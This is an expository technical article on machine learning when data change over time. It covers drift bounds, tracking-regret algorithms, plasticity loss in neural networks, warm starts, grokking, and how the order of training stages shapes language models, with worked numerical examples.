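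| Observations averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.003 | 0.161 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.250 | 0.266 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 2.500 | 2.505 |

For noise $\sigma$ and drift $\Delta$ per step, the sum is smallest at $w = (\sigma/\Delta)^{2/3}$, where it equals $1.5\,(\sigma^2\Delta)^{1/3}$. In this example, the minimum is 0.075, at $w = 100$. Even a learner with a million observations should average only the last hundred, because the older ones describe a value that has since changed. Halving the minimum error would require the drift to be eight times slower.

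A learner can do better if it assumes more about the drift. If the drift is perfectly steady, fitting a straight line to the last 10,000 observations gives the current value to within about 0.01, and more data would reduce the error further. But if the quantity rose for 5,000 steps and then fell at the same rate for 5,000, the fitted line is flat and its estimate is off by 1.25, while the average of the last hundred observations is as accurate as before. The learner can detect this mistake from past data, but it can't tell from them whether a drift that has been steady so far will reverse tomorrow.

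### Bounds for slow drift

The same trade-off applies to classifiers. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider independent examples whose distribution changes by at most $\Delta$ per step, in the sense that no event's probability changes by more. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the expected gap between error on the last $w$ examples and true error now, for every classifier at once, is at most on the order of

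$$\sqrt{d/w} + w\Delta .$$

The square root comes from applying uniform convergence to the average distribution over the window. The other term allows for the difference between that average and the current distribution. The best window has about $(d/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$ examples and gives a bound of order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. Philip Long showed in 1998 that this bound is achievable. Ignoring constants, if $d = 10$ and the drift is one in a million per step, the best window has about 21,500 examples and the bound is about 0.04.

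Until recently, choosing the window required knowing a limit on the drift. Practitioners seldom know one, and they can't easily measure the drift because each distribution supplies only one example. Mazzetto and Upfal's learner doesn't need to measure it. The learner starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. Each time, it compares every hypothesis's error rate on the last $w$ examples with its error rate on the last $2w$, and it stops if the difference for any hypothesis in the class exceeds four times the allowance for sampling noise. The resulting bound is within a constant factor of the best that any window could give. If there is no drift, the learner does almost as well as one designed for a fixed distribution. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) extends the approach to estimating the probabilities of separate outcomes,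 even when new outcomes can appear.

The method requires no assumptions about the drift, but its bound is informative only if the recent past resembles the present. If the distribution changed completely at the latest step, the only relevant window contains just the latest example.

Without noise in the labels, learners can track faster changes. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies inputs from a fixed distribution, labelled by a rule that changes on at most a share $\Delta$ of inputs per step. The error is then at most of order $\sqrt{d\Delta\log(1/\Delta)}$. With the same numbers as before, this is about 0.012. The bound improves because, without noise, the error due to limited data falls roughly as $d/w$ instead of $\sqrt{d/w}$. The paper's own learner does not need to know $\Delta$. It uses the longest stretch of recent data that some rule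 in its class still fits with few mistakes.

Hanneke and colleagues also recount a result by David Helmbold and Long that, for linear classifiers in $n$ dimensions, no learner can guarantee an error below about $\sqrt{n\Delta}/7.4$, however long it has been learning. This lower bound disappears only if the changes per step shrink to zero, in which case the upper bound on the error also shrinks to zero.

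### Regret against predictors that switch

Regret bounds hold for every sequence of data, but only relative to a comparison group. For an ordinary Bayesian mixture, the group is the set of fixed hypotheses it mixes, called experts. With $N$ equally weighted experts, the mixture's regret against the best one is at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

Doing nearly as well as the best single expert can be a very low standard. Suppose one expert always assigns 90% probability to a 1, another always assigns 90% to a 0, and the data are a thousand ones followed by a thousand zeros. Each expert predicts well for one half of the data and terribly for the other. By the end of the ones, the mixture has put nearly all its weight on the first expert, and it takes a thousand zeros to restore the balance. The mixture meets its regret bound, yet it does much worse than a forecaster that always assigns 50% to each outcome.

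*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) therefore compares the learner with the best sequence of experts that switches at most $k$ times. The learner's extra loss relative to that sequence is called the tracking regret. Their Fixed Share algorithm updates the weights as usual after each observation, then takes a share $\alpha$ of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all the experts. No expert's weight falls below $\alpha/N$, so an expert that has done badly for a long time can recover quickly. In the example, with $\alpha = 1/1{,}999$, four zeros are enough to shift the balance of weight.

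Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, show that Fixed Share is itself a Bayesian mixture, with whole sequences of experts as its hypotheses. A sequence of length $n$ with $k$ switches has a prior weight of at least

$$N^{-(k+1)}\,\alpha^k\,(1-\alpha)^{n-1-k},$$

because the learner chooses an expert $k+1$ times, switches $k$ times and otherwise stays. As with any mixture, the regret is at most minus the logarithm of this weight:

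$$\text{tracking regret} \le (k+1)\log_2 N + k\log_2\frac1\alpha + (n-1-k)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

The bound is lowest when $\alpha$ equals the actual switching frequency, $k/(n-1)$. The table applies it to the two thousand bits.

| Predictor | Total log loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Either expert alone | 3,474 |
| Ordinary mixture of the two | 3,474 |
| Fair coin | 2,000 |
| Fixed Share with $\alpha = 0.1$ | at most 613 |
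| Fixed Share with $\alpha = 1/1{,}999$ | at most 318 |
| Best sequence with one switch | 304 |

The regret per step shrinks to zero if the number of switches stays the same as the data grow and $\alpha$ matches their frequency, but not if the best expert keeps changing every hundred steps or so. In that case, with two experts and the ideal $\alpha$ of 0.01, the bound stays at about 0.09 bits per step. For other bounded losses, *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) quotes a regret bound of order $\sqrt{ST\log(KT/S)}$ for $K$ experts, $T$ steps and $S-1$ switches, which also grows in proportion to $T$ when switches occur at a constant rate.

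Koolen and de Rooij's bound holds whatever produces the data, so they do not treat the prior as a belief about the world. But a small regret means a small loss only if some sequence with few switches predicts well, and that depends on the world. The choice of $\alpha$ also affects the learner's predictions. After a thousand ones, a learner with a large $\alpha$ is less confident of another 1 than a learner with a small $\alpha$. Koolen and de Rooij also describe versions that lower the switching rate over time or learn it from the data. These replace a preference for one rate with a preference about how the rate behaves.

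### Consistency when inputs follow any process

Hanneke asks which sequences of inputs allow a learner to reach zero average error whatever the labelling rule. The inputs may come from any random process, but one fixed function labels them without noise.

The condition concerns the share of inputs that fall in a set $A$ in the long run,

$$\hat\mu(A) = \limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \mathbf{1}[X_t \in A].$$

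A learner that trains for a while and then stops updating can succeed, given enough training, if and only if the expected value of $\hat\mu(A_k)$ tends to zero as $k$ grows, for every sequence of sets $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$ with no point common to all of them. The sequence that swings between two values meets this condition, although its frequencies never settle, because a learner needs to see only two labels. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... fails it because the sets $A_k = \{k, k+1, \dots\}$ have no point common to all of them, yet each contains all but the first $k-1$ inputs. Every input in this sequence is new, so the no-free-lunch count applies at every step.

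A learner that receives the correct label after each prediction can cope with more kinds of changing data than one that stops training. Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, and so on, with each number $m$ appearing $m$ times. If a learner stops training after a million steps, almost every later number will be missing from its training data. A learner that keeps receiving labels can memorise the label for each number, so it errs at most once per number. The first million steps contain only about 1,414 different numbers, so its error rate over those steps is at most about 0.14%, and this bound keeps falling as the sequence continues.

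Blanchard (2022) proved in *Universal Online Learning* that this kind of learning is possible exactly when the number of regions the process visits grows more slowly than the number of steps, however the input space is divided into countably many regions. He also found a single learner that succeeds on every such process. It copies the label of the nearest past example, but deletes each example after using it twice. The usual nearest-neighbour rule fails on some of these processes because it can keep copying a misleading example indefinitely. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022) showed in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* that when the loss has no upper limit, learning is possible only if the process visits finitely many different inputs, in which case memorising is enough.

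These conditions are far weaker than i.i.d. data, but Hanneke proved that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process meets them when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to assume that learning is possible. The theorems also require a fixed labelling rule. *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) summarises later work that drops this restriction and even lets an adversary choose the labels. However, that work compares the learner with the best fixed function, and both can still have a high error if the rule changes.

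### Learning only from one's own choices

Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet mainly study a learner that sees only the results of its own actions. For example, an online store learns whether a customer buys the product it recommended, but not whether the customer would have bought another.

Suppose 40% of customers would buy product A and 30% would buy product B, and the store drops A for good if the first three customers refuse it. This happens with probability $0.6^3$, or about 22%. The store then goes on selling the worse product however many customers it serves, because it collects no more data on A. If tastes are stable, it can avoid this by continuing to try each product at ever longer intervals. If tastes change, A may have become popular since the last trial, so long intervals are risky, but frequent trials of a less popular product lose sales.

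Blanchard and colleagues proved that when rewards can change over time, no single learner succeeds on every process where some learner could, at least for a finite set of actions and a continuous range of contexts. Such a learner exists for all the online problems that theorists had previously studied this way. The proof uses a safe action that always gives a fairly high reward and an uncertain one that does well only in some contexts. On some processes, the learner must almost stop trying the uncertain action, because it loses too much reward by trying it. On others, the same contexts keep returning, and a good policy takes the uncertain action in exactly the contexts where it does well, but a learner that has almost stopped trying that action cannot identify them. If rewards may also depend on the learner's past actions, the learner has to know something in advance about how fast contexts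 repeat.

### Learning the pattern of change

When changes follow a pattern, a learner can try to predict them. In *Prospective Learning* (2024), De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. A learner that must make the same prediction at every step is wrong half the time, however much data it has. One that can alternate between two predictions reaches the lowest possible error, 20%.

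Their learner chooses a whole sequence of predictors, one for each future step, by minimising error on past data. In practice, they give a neural network the time as an extra input. They tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where the data cycled through four labelling tasks, switching every ten steps. The learner's error approached the lowest possible, while three methods that ignored the time did much worse.

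The encoding of time introduces its own bias. De Silva and colleagues represented time by waves that repeat every 2, 4, 6 steps and so on, which suits a task that repeats every 40 steps. The point at which time enters the network also matters. Adding it to the CIFAR-10 images instead of near the output raised the error by almost 20 percentage points.

Some changes are predictable only in the short term. If each bit differs from the last with probability 0.9, a learner can predict the next bit well, but its predictions for the distant future are no better than chance. In such cases, De Silva and colleagues give near steps more weight than distant ones. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the lowest achievable error in this example is 0.357.

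De Silva and colleagues prove that their learner approaches the lowest possible future error if two conditions hold. The learner chooses from growing classes of predictor sequences, and these classes must eventually include sequences close to the best possible. Past error must also become a reliable guide to future error for every sequence in the class at once. An earlier paper, *Prospective Learning* (2022), conjectured that some series of tasks can be learned only in this way. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) adds a version based on decision trees and extends the approach to foraging, where the learner acts. De Silva and colleagues leave open which processes can be learned this way and where the method will beat standard ones in practice.

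### Green, grue and the meaning of change

The condition about past and future error excludes a familiar kind of rule, one that agrees with the truth up to, say, step 50,000 and gives the opposite answer from then on. At step 40,000 its past error is as low as the true rule's, but its long-run future error is as high as possible. The learner's class can't include it at that stage if past error is to be a reliable guide to future error. The class can safely include it later, once there are enough data from after the switch to reveal its errors.

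This is Goodman's "grue" problem again, with step 50,000 in place of the date $t$. A rule that switches at a future date fits the data so far exactly as well as the same rule without the switch. Learners that take time as an input can represent many such rules, so they need an inductive bias about when and how switches occur. A prior over switching sequences, a set of waves, and a class that admits rules in a certain order each provide one.

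A learner cannot avoid this simply by assuming that the world changes little. Goodman also defined "bleen", the reverse of grue, as blue if first examined before $t$ and green otherwise. If emeralds stay green, a record in green and blue never changes, while a record in grue and bleen switches from all grue to all bleen at $t$, which is the largest drift possible in one step. If emeralds turn blue at $t$, the record in green and blue switches and the other stays the same. Limiting the drift or the number of switches therefore favours different predictions in the two vocabularies. Data from before $t$ cannot settle which vocabulary to use, because they are equally steady in both.

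## How changing data alter what a network learns

Gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero and trained on the single input (1, 2) with target 5, ends at the weights (1, 2), the smallest perfect fit. If the model has first learned another task, whose only example is the input (1, 0) with target 3, it starts the new task at the weights (3, 0). Every step on the new task adds a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights move to (3.4, 0.8), the perfect fit nearest to (3, 0). The final data are the same and the final loss is again zero, but the model now predicts 7.6 instead of 4 for the input (2, 1).

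This is called path dependence, because the final solution depends on the order of the data, the starting weights or earlier training. With the two tasks in the opposite order, the weights end at (3, 2) and the prediction is 8. Longer training on the last task cannot remove the difference, because the gradient is zero at every perfect fit. If the model trains on both examples together, only (3, 1) fits them, and training reaches it from every starting point. In neural networks, though, history can matter even when all the old data stay in the training set.

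### Warm starts

When new data arrive, engineers would like to continue training from the network's current weights instead of starting again. Ash and Adams (2019) tested this practice, called warm-starting, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained some networks on a random half of an image collection until convergence, then on the whole collection. They trained others on the whole collection from random weights. The table gives some of the networks' accuracies on held-out images, in per cent. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of object, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

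| Network and optimiser | Collection | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| ResNet, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| ResNet, Adam | SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | SVHN | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5 | 39.6 |

The warm-started ResNets fitted the full CIFAR-10 training set as well as the fresh ones. Both halves of the data came from the same distribution, and the second round included every image from the first, so neither a shift in the data nor missing examples can explain the gap in test accuracy. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and warm-starting lowered its test accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any dataset.

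A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to harm generalisation. Ash and Adams also tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in each round. Some warm-started networks then generalised as well as freshly initialised ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their weights from the first round, so those settings had mostly erased what the networks learned in that round.

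### Runs that differ only in their random seed

The order of examples within a single dataset can matter too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which produces the label.

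On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Apparently, the rule that a sentence implies anything made from its own words works well enough on MNLI that neither training nor the usual test penalises it much.

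The models that generalised and those that relied on shared words also lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space, according to work by Juneja and colleagues cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

Some differences in test error between runs arise only because the test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on MRPC, a small task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between the trained models. The range of 0% to 66% on the swapped sentences is also too wide to be explained by a finite test set. Knowing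 the architecture, the data and the optimiser is therefore enough to predict BERT's accuracy on MNLI closely, but not how a particular run will handle the swapped sentences.

### Networks that stop learning

In the warm-start experiments, the networks could still fit the new data, but after many changes of task, networks may lose even that ability. Researchers call both problems plasticity loss. Plasticity loss differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks after learning new ones.

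Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, made a long series of equally hard tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, the network had to distinguish two of 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, networks reached up to 88% accuracy on new images. By the 2,000th task, they were only slightly better than a linear model, or worse than one, at every step size tested.

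In another experiment, researchers trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-100, then added five more at a time until it had all 100, always keeping the old classes in the training set. At first the network did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

A network's training data can change even when its environment does not. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. The floor's friction stayed constant, but the robot's data changed with its own behaviour. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every trial.

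### Frozen and duplicate units

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) asked why further training does not repair such networks. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, they proved that gradient descent cannot escape two kinds of region in weight space.

Some units can be frozen. A ReLU unit whose input is always negative outputs zero, and small changes to its incoming weights leave the output at zero, so those weights have zero gradient and never change. Units can also be duplicates, with the same output and the same effect on later layers. Duplicates receive the same gradients, so they remain duplicates and the network has fewer distinct units. New labels alone cannot separate them, and neither can switching from SGD to Adam, unless Adam's running averages already differ between the duplicates.

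Late in training on a fixed dataset, a network often gives all images of a class nearly the same internal representation. This compression can help it generalise to new images of those classes. Joudaki and colleagues argue that it also pushes units to become duplicates of one another, while pressure to keep features distinct can push other units into a range where they stop updating. If so, the compression that helps the network on its current data makes it harder for the network to learn when the data change.

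Researchers trained four kinds of network on 40 successive tasks of five classes each. Frozen or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell, which fits the theory but does not show which caused the other. The proofs cover only exact duplicates and units that stay frozen on the new data. A unit that is silent on old images may respond to new ones, and near-duplicates can slowly become less alike. When the researchers built networks with exact duplicates, the duplicates stayed identical under ordinary training, as predicted. In simple networks, adding noise of 1% of the gradient's size for a single step was enough to start separating them.

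### Grokking and the effective learning rate

Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data, happens even when the data never change. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) proposed that grokking depends on the same process as recovery from a warm start. In both cases the network has to replace the features it starts with, which are random features that let it memorise the examples in grokking and features learned from earlier data after a warm start.

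Their explanation centres on the effective learning rate, which measures the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. If multiplying all the weights $\theta$ by a positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, then for a learning rate $\eta$ the effective rate is

$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\ \text{ for Adam.}$$

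If the weights double in size during training, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter under gradient descent and to half under Adam. The network may then keep adjusting its outputs while hardly changing its internal features.

Lyle and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 117 (keeping only the remainder after division by 117), using a fifth of the 13,689 possible pairs. Nearly all the networks fitted the training pairs within about a thousand steps. When they regularly rescaled a network's weights to their original size, it generalised quickly at suitable learning rates, with or without strong weight decay. Weight decay keeps weights small, and many researchers had considered it essential for grokking. The rescaling results suggest that it helps largely by keeping the effective learning rate high.

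The experimenters could also choose when grokking happened by training networks at a low rate for up to several hundred thousand steps and then raising the rate. Raising it to 0.01 changed the internal features and led to generalisation, but raising it to 0.001 did neither. A high rate was not always enough. In transformers with layer normalisation, the signals entering the attention layer were too large, and the networks generalised only when the experimenters also scaled those signals down.

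The same treatment worked for warm starts. Networks trained first on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, and then on all of it, reached the same final accuracy if the experimenters controlled the size of the weights and raised the learning rate for the second round. When they did not control the size of the weights, raising the learning rate changed the features less and left a gap in final accuracy. In reinforcement learning on Atari games, repeatedly raising the learning rate helped in some games and made training unstable in others. Results were better when the increases stopped early in training.

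Lyle and colleagues attribute plasticity loss to too little feature learning, while Joudaki and colleagues describe it as feature learning carried too far. Both accounts can be right if a network compresses its features heavily on the first task and then changes them too little on the second. But they disagree about the remedy when units have exactly zero gradient or are exact duplicates. A higher learning rate cannot move the former or separate the latter, so the success of higher rates on CIFAR-10 suggests that those networks were not fully trapped in either state.

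### Does gradual change avoid the problem?

Most experiments on plasticity loss switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, varied how quickly the tasks changed. In one experiment, a four-layer network learned random labels for MNIST images, with new labels for each task. After 50 abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100% to chance. In the gradual version, each image's label shifted in steps from the old class to an even mixture of all classes, and then to the new class. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with 50 steps per change, apart from a slight decline after the 35th task, but fell considerably with only two steps.

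A small language model showed a similar pattern when it had to learn a series of ciphers and apply them to new text. Its performance dropped sharply after about 12 abrupt changes of cipher but held up when the share of examples from the next cipher grew gradually.

Liu and Mou attribute this to the shape of the loss. If a task changes slightly, the valley that contains the current weights moves slightly, and gradient descent can follow it. Their proof assumes that each new loss function is a slightly distorted copy of the last one, so an equally good solution always exists nearby. This may not hold when real tasks change.

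A network can also keep its ability to fit new data without generalising as a fresh network would. In the linear example, suppose the task changes in tiny steps from the input (1, 0) with target 3 to (1, 2) with target 5, passing through inputs $(1, s)$ with targets $3 + s$. If the model refits at each step, its weights end at about (3.89, 0.55). After an abrupt change they end at (3.4, 0.8), which is closer to the (1, 2) that a fresh model reaches. A gradual change can therefore make every new task easy to fit and still leave the old task with more influence on the final weights. The drift guarantees for learners that use only recent data do not cover this effect, because they assume that old examples stop influencing the learner once it discards them.

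### Noise in reinforcement learning

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) studies agents that learn to control simulated bodies from noisy observations or with noisy actions. Random errors would tend to average out if an agent gave equal weight to early and late experience, but early errors can have a lasting effect if it learns too much from early experience and then loses plasticity.

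One study measured plasticity during training by giving a copy of the network a new regression task and a fixed number of steps to learn it. Plasticity was the fraction by which the copy's loss fell, $(L - L')/L$, where $L$ is the loss before those steps and $L'$ the loss after. Plasticity declined most early in training. On the two harder tasks, networks trained with more observation noise had lower plasticity, and resetting the networks to random weights every 200,000 steps improved the final results. Averaged over all three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with the level of observation noise, as the hypothesis predicts. Resets also helped with action noise, but their advantage did not grow with the noise level.

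On the easiest task, the pattern reversed. Noise preserved plasticity, but the more plastic agents did slightly worse. In the most severe failure, the agent's estimates of future reward grew out of control. These estimates are partly trained on other estimates, so errors can compound. Resets also helped prevent this growth, so their success alone does not show that plasticity loss caused the failure.

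### Language models and RL's Razor

Language models go through several stages of training, starting with pretraining on a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Each stage after pretraining starts from the weights the previous stage left, so it resembles the second task in the linear example.

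Developers who fine-tune a model often want it to keep some of the effects of its earlier training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They tried both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with many settings of each. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better on unrelated tests of older abilities. The same difference appeared in a robot-control model.

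To find out why, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different ways of choosing labels were perfect. They then measured how much the network forgot about a separate task, classifying clothes. The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new models' outputs on the digits, which accounted for 96% of the variation, while several measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%.

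Suppose that any even label counts as correct for a picture of a 4, and that the model gives probability 0.3 to the label 4, 0.1 to 8 and 0.6 to odd labels. Ideal reinforcement learning removes the odd labels and scales up the other two in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is then 1.3 bits, the lowest possible for a model that is always correct. Supervised fine-tuning on data that happen to label every such picture 8 also makes the model always correct, but the divergence is 3.3 bits.

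Shenfeld and colleagues call this preference for the nearest successful model RL's Razor. They proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. This result resembles the theorem for linear models, with distance between outputs in place of distance between weights. The proof requires the set of possible models to be convex, which is generally not true of neural networks. The theorem also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although the theorem's version predicted it nearly as well, at 93%.

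Their experiments support the mechanism more strongly. Learning from the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Penalising wrong answers from another model did not help much. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on digit labels chosen to minimise divergence from the original model, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from staying close to the original model, which supervised fine-tuning can also do with suitable data. The researchers do not know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

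### The order of training stages

A calculation for two small steps shows how order leaves a mark. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients for two data sources at the starting weights, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the matrices that describe how these gradients change as the weights move. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, gives the difference between training on A then B and on B then A, with step size $\eta$, as approximately

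$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B).$$

The first step changes the gradient that the second step follows. In the linear example, let A be the input (1, 0) with target 3 and B the input (1, 2) with target 5. Starting from zero, one step of size 0.1 on each gives (0.77, 0.94) for A then B and (0.75, 1.00) for B then A. The difference is (0.02, −0.06), exactly what the formula gives. Across four language models, Sweeney used the formula to match two trained models to the orders in which they had seen the sources, and was right 92% of the time. The trace of the order faded with further training.

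The order of whole training stages also affects the result. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a student model on answers the student generates. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning and models trained by distillation responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning, even when they started it with equal accuracy. In one case, reinforcement learning made a student much stronger, but later distillation damaged it.

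Earlier stages of training can have similar hidden effects. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that had similar instruction-following, refusal rates and general ability after supervised fine-tuning. After identical further training, some lost more of their tendency to refuse than others. The paper traces this difference to the data used at the end of pretraining. Developers who compare two models only on these measures could therefore wrongly expect them to respond alike to the next stage.

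The order of training data affects some abilities more than others. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested several orderings of the same text on models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Putting text with more varied verbs first raised accuracy on one kind of question construction by about 9 percentage points on average, but did not help the largest model. Ordering text by the age at which people learn its words had no consistent effect on the grammar tests.

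### What a prediction has to start from

Past training affects later training only through the current weights and the optimiser's running averages. Someone who had these, and knew the coming data, their order and the training settings, could in principle calculate the result without knowing the training history. Test scores are a poor substitute for the weights, as the matched language models show. Someone without access to the weights can use the training history as evidence, especially which data came last, what order the stages ran in and how the learning rate changed. If the order of the coming examples is random, the best possible prediction may be a range of outcomes, like the range across the 100 BERT runs. Optimiser convergence theorems can still help, provided they account for the starting point, as the one for linear models does.

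### Restoring a fresh start

Retraining from random weights on all the data removes the influence of earlier training, but it is expensive and discards useful knowledge. Ash and Adams proposed a compromise called shrink and perturb, which multiplies every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little noise before each new round. In the linear example without noise, the final weights are

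$$(1, 2) + \lambda\,(2.4, -1.2),$$

so halving the old weights also halves their effect on the solution. Since rescaling does not affect the predicted classes of a ReLU network without bias terms or normalisation layers, such a network keeps what it has learned while becoming easier to change. The method closed the warm-start gap in several of their image experiments. Stronger shrinking generally gave better accuracy but made training slower.

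Dohare and colleagues introduced continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of little-used units at each step. It eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, where shrink and perturb only reduced it. They conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component that gradient descent lacks. But the evidence for that conclusion is mixed, because in their ImageNet experiment a penalty on large weights also kept performance improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Normalisation increased plasticity loss in their experiments but reduced it in those of Joudaki and colleagues.

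Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace each weight matrix with the nearest one whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1. The new matrix scales all input directions equally, as in many good random starting points. On image tasks the method generally matched or beat shrink and perturb. They also tested it on a language model with 100 million parameters, which they pretrained on one collection of text and then trained on a larger mixture. A full reset did worse there than simply continuing to train, because the restored plasticity did not make up for the lost knowledge. Their method did better than both, though it assumes that the old data are still available.

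A network that matches a fresh network's accuracy may still generalise differently, since the BERT runs had almost equal accuracy on MNLI but disagreed about swapped sentences. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network that has escaped from frozen or duplicate units can generalise as well as one trained from random weights.
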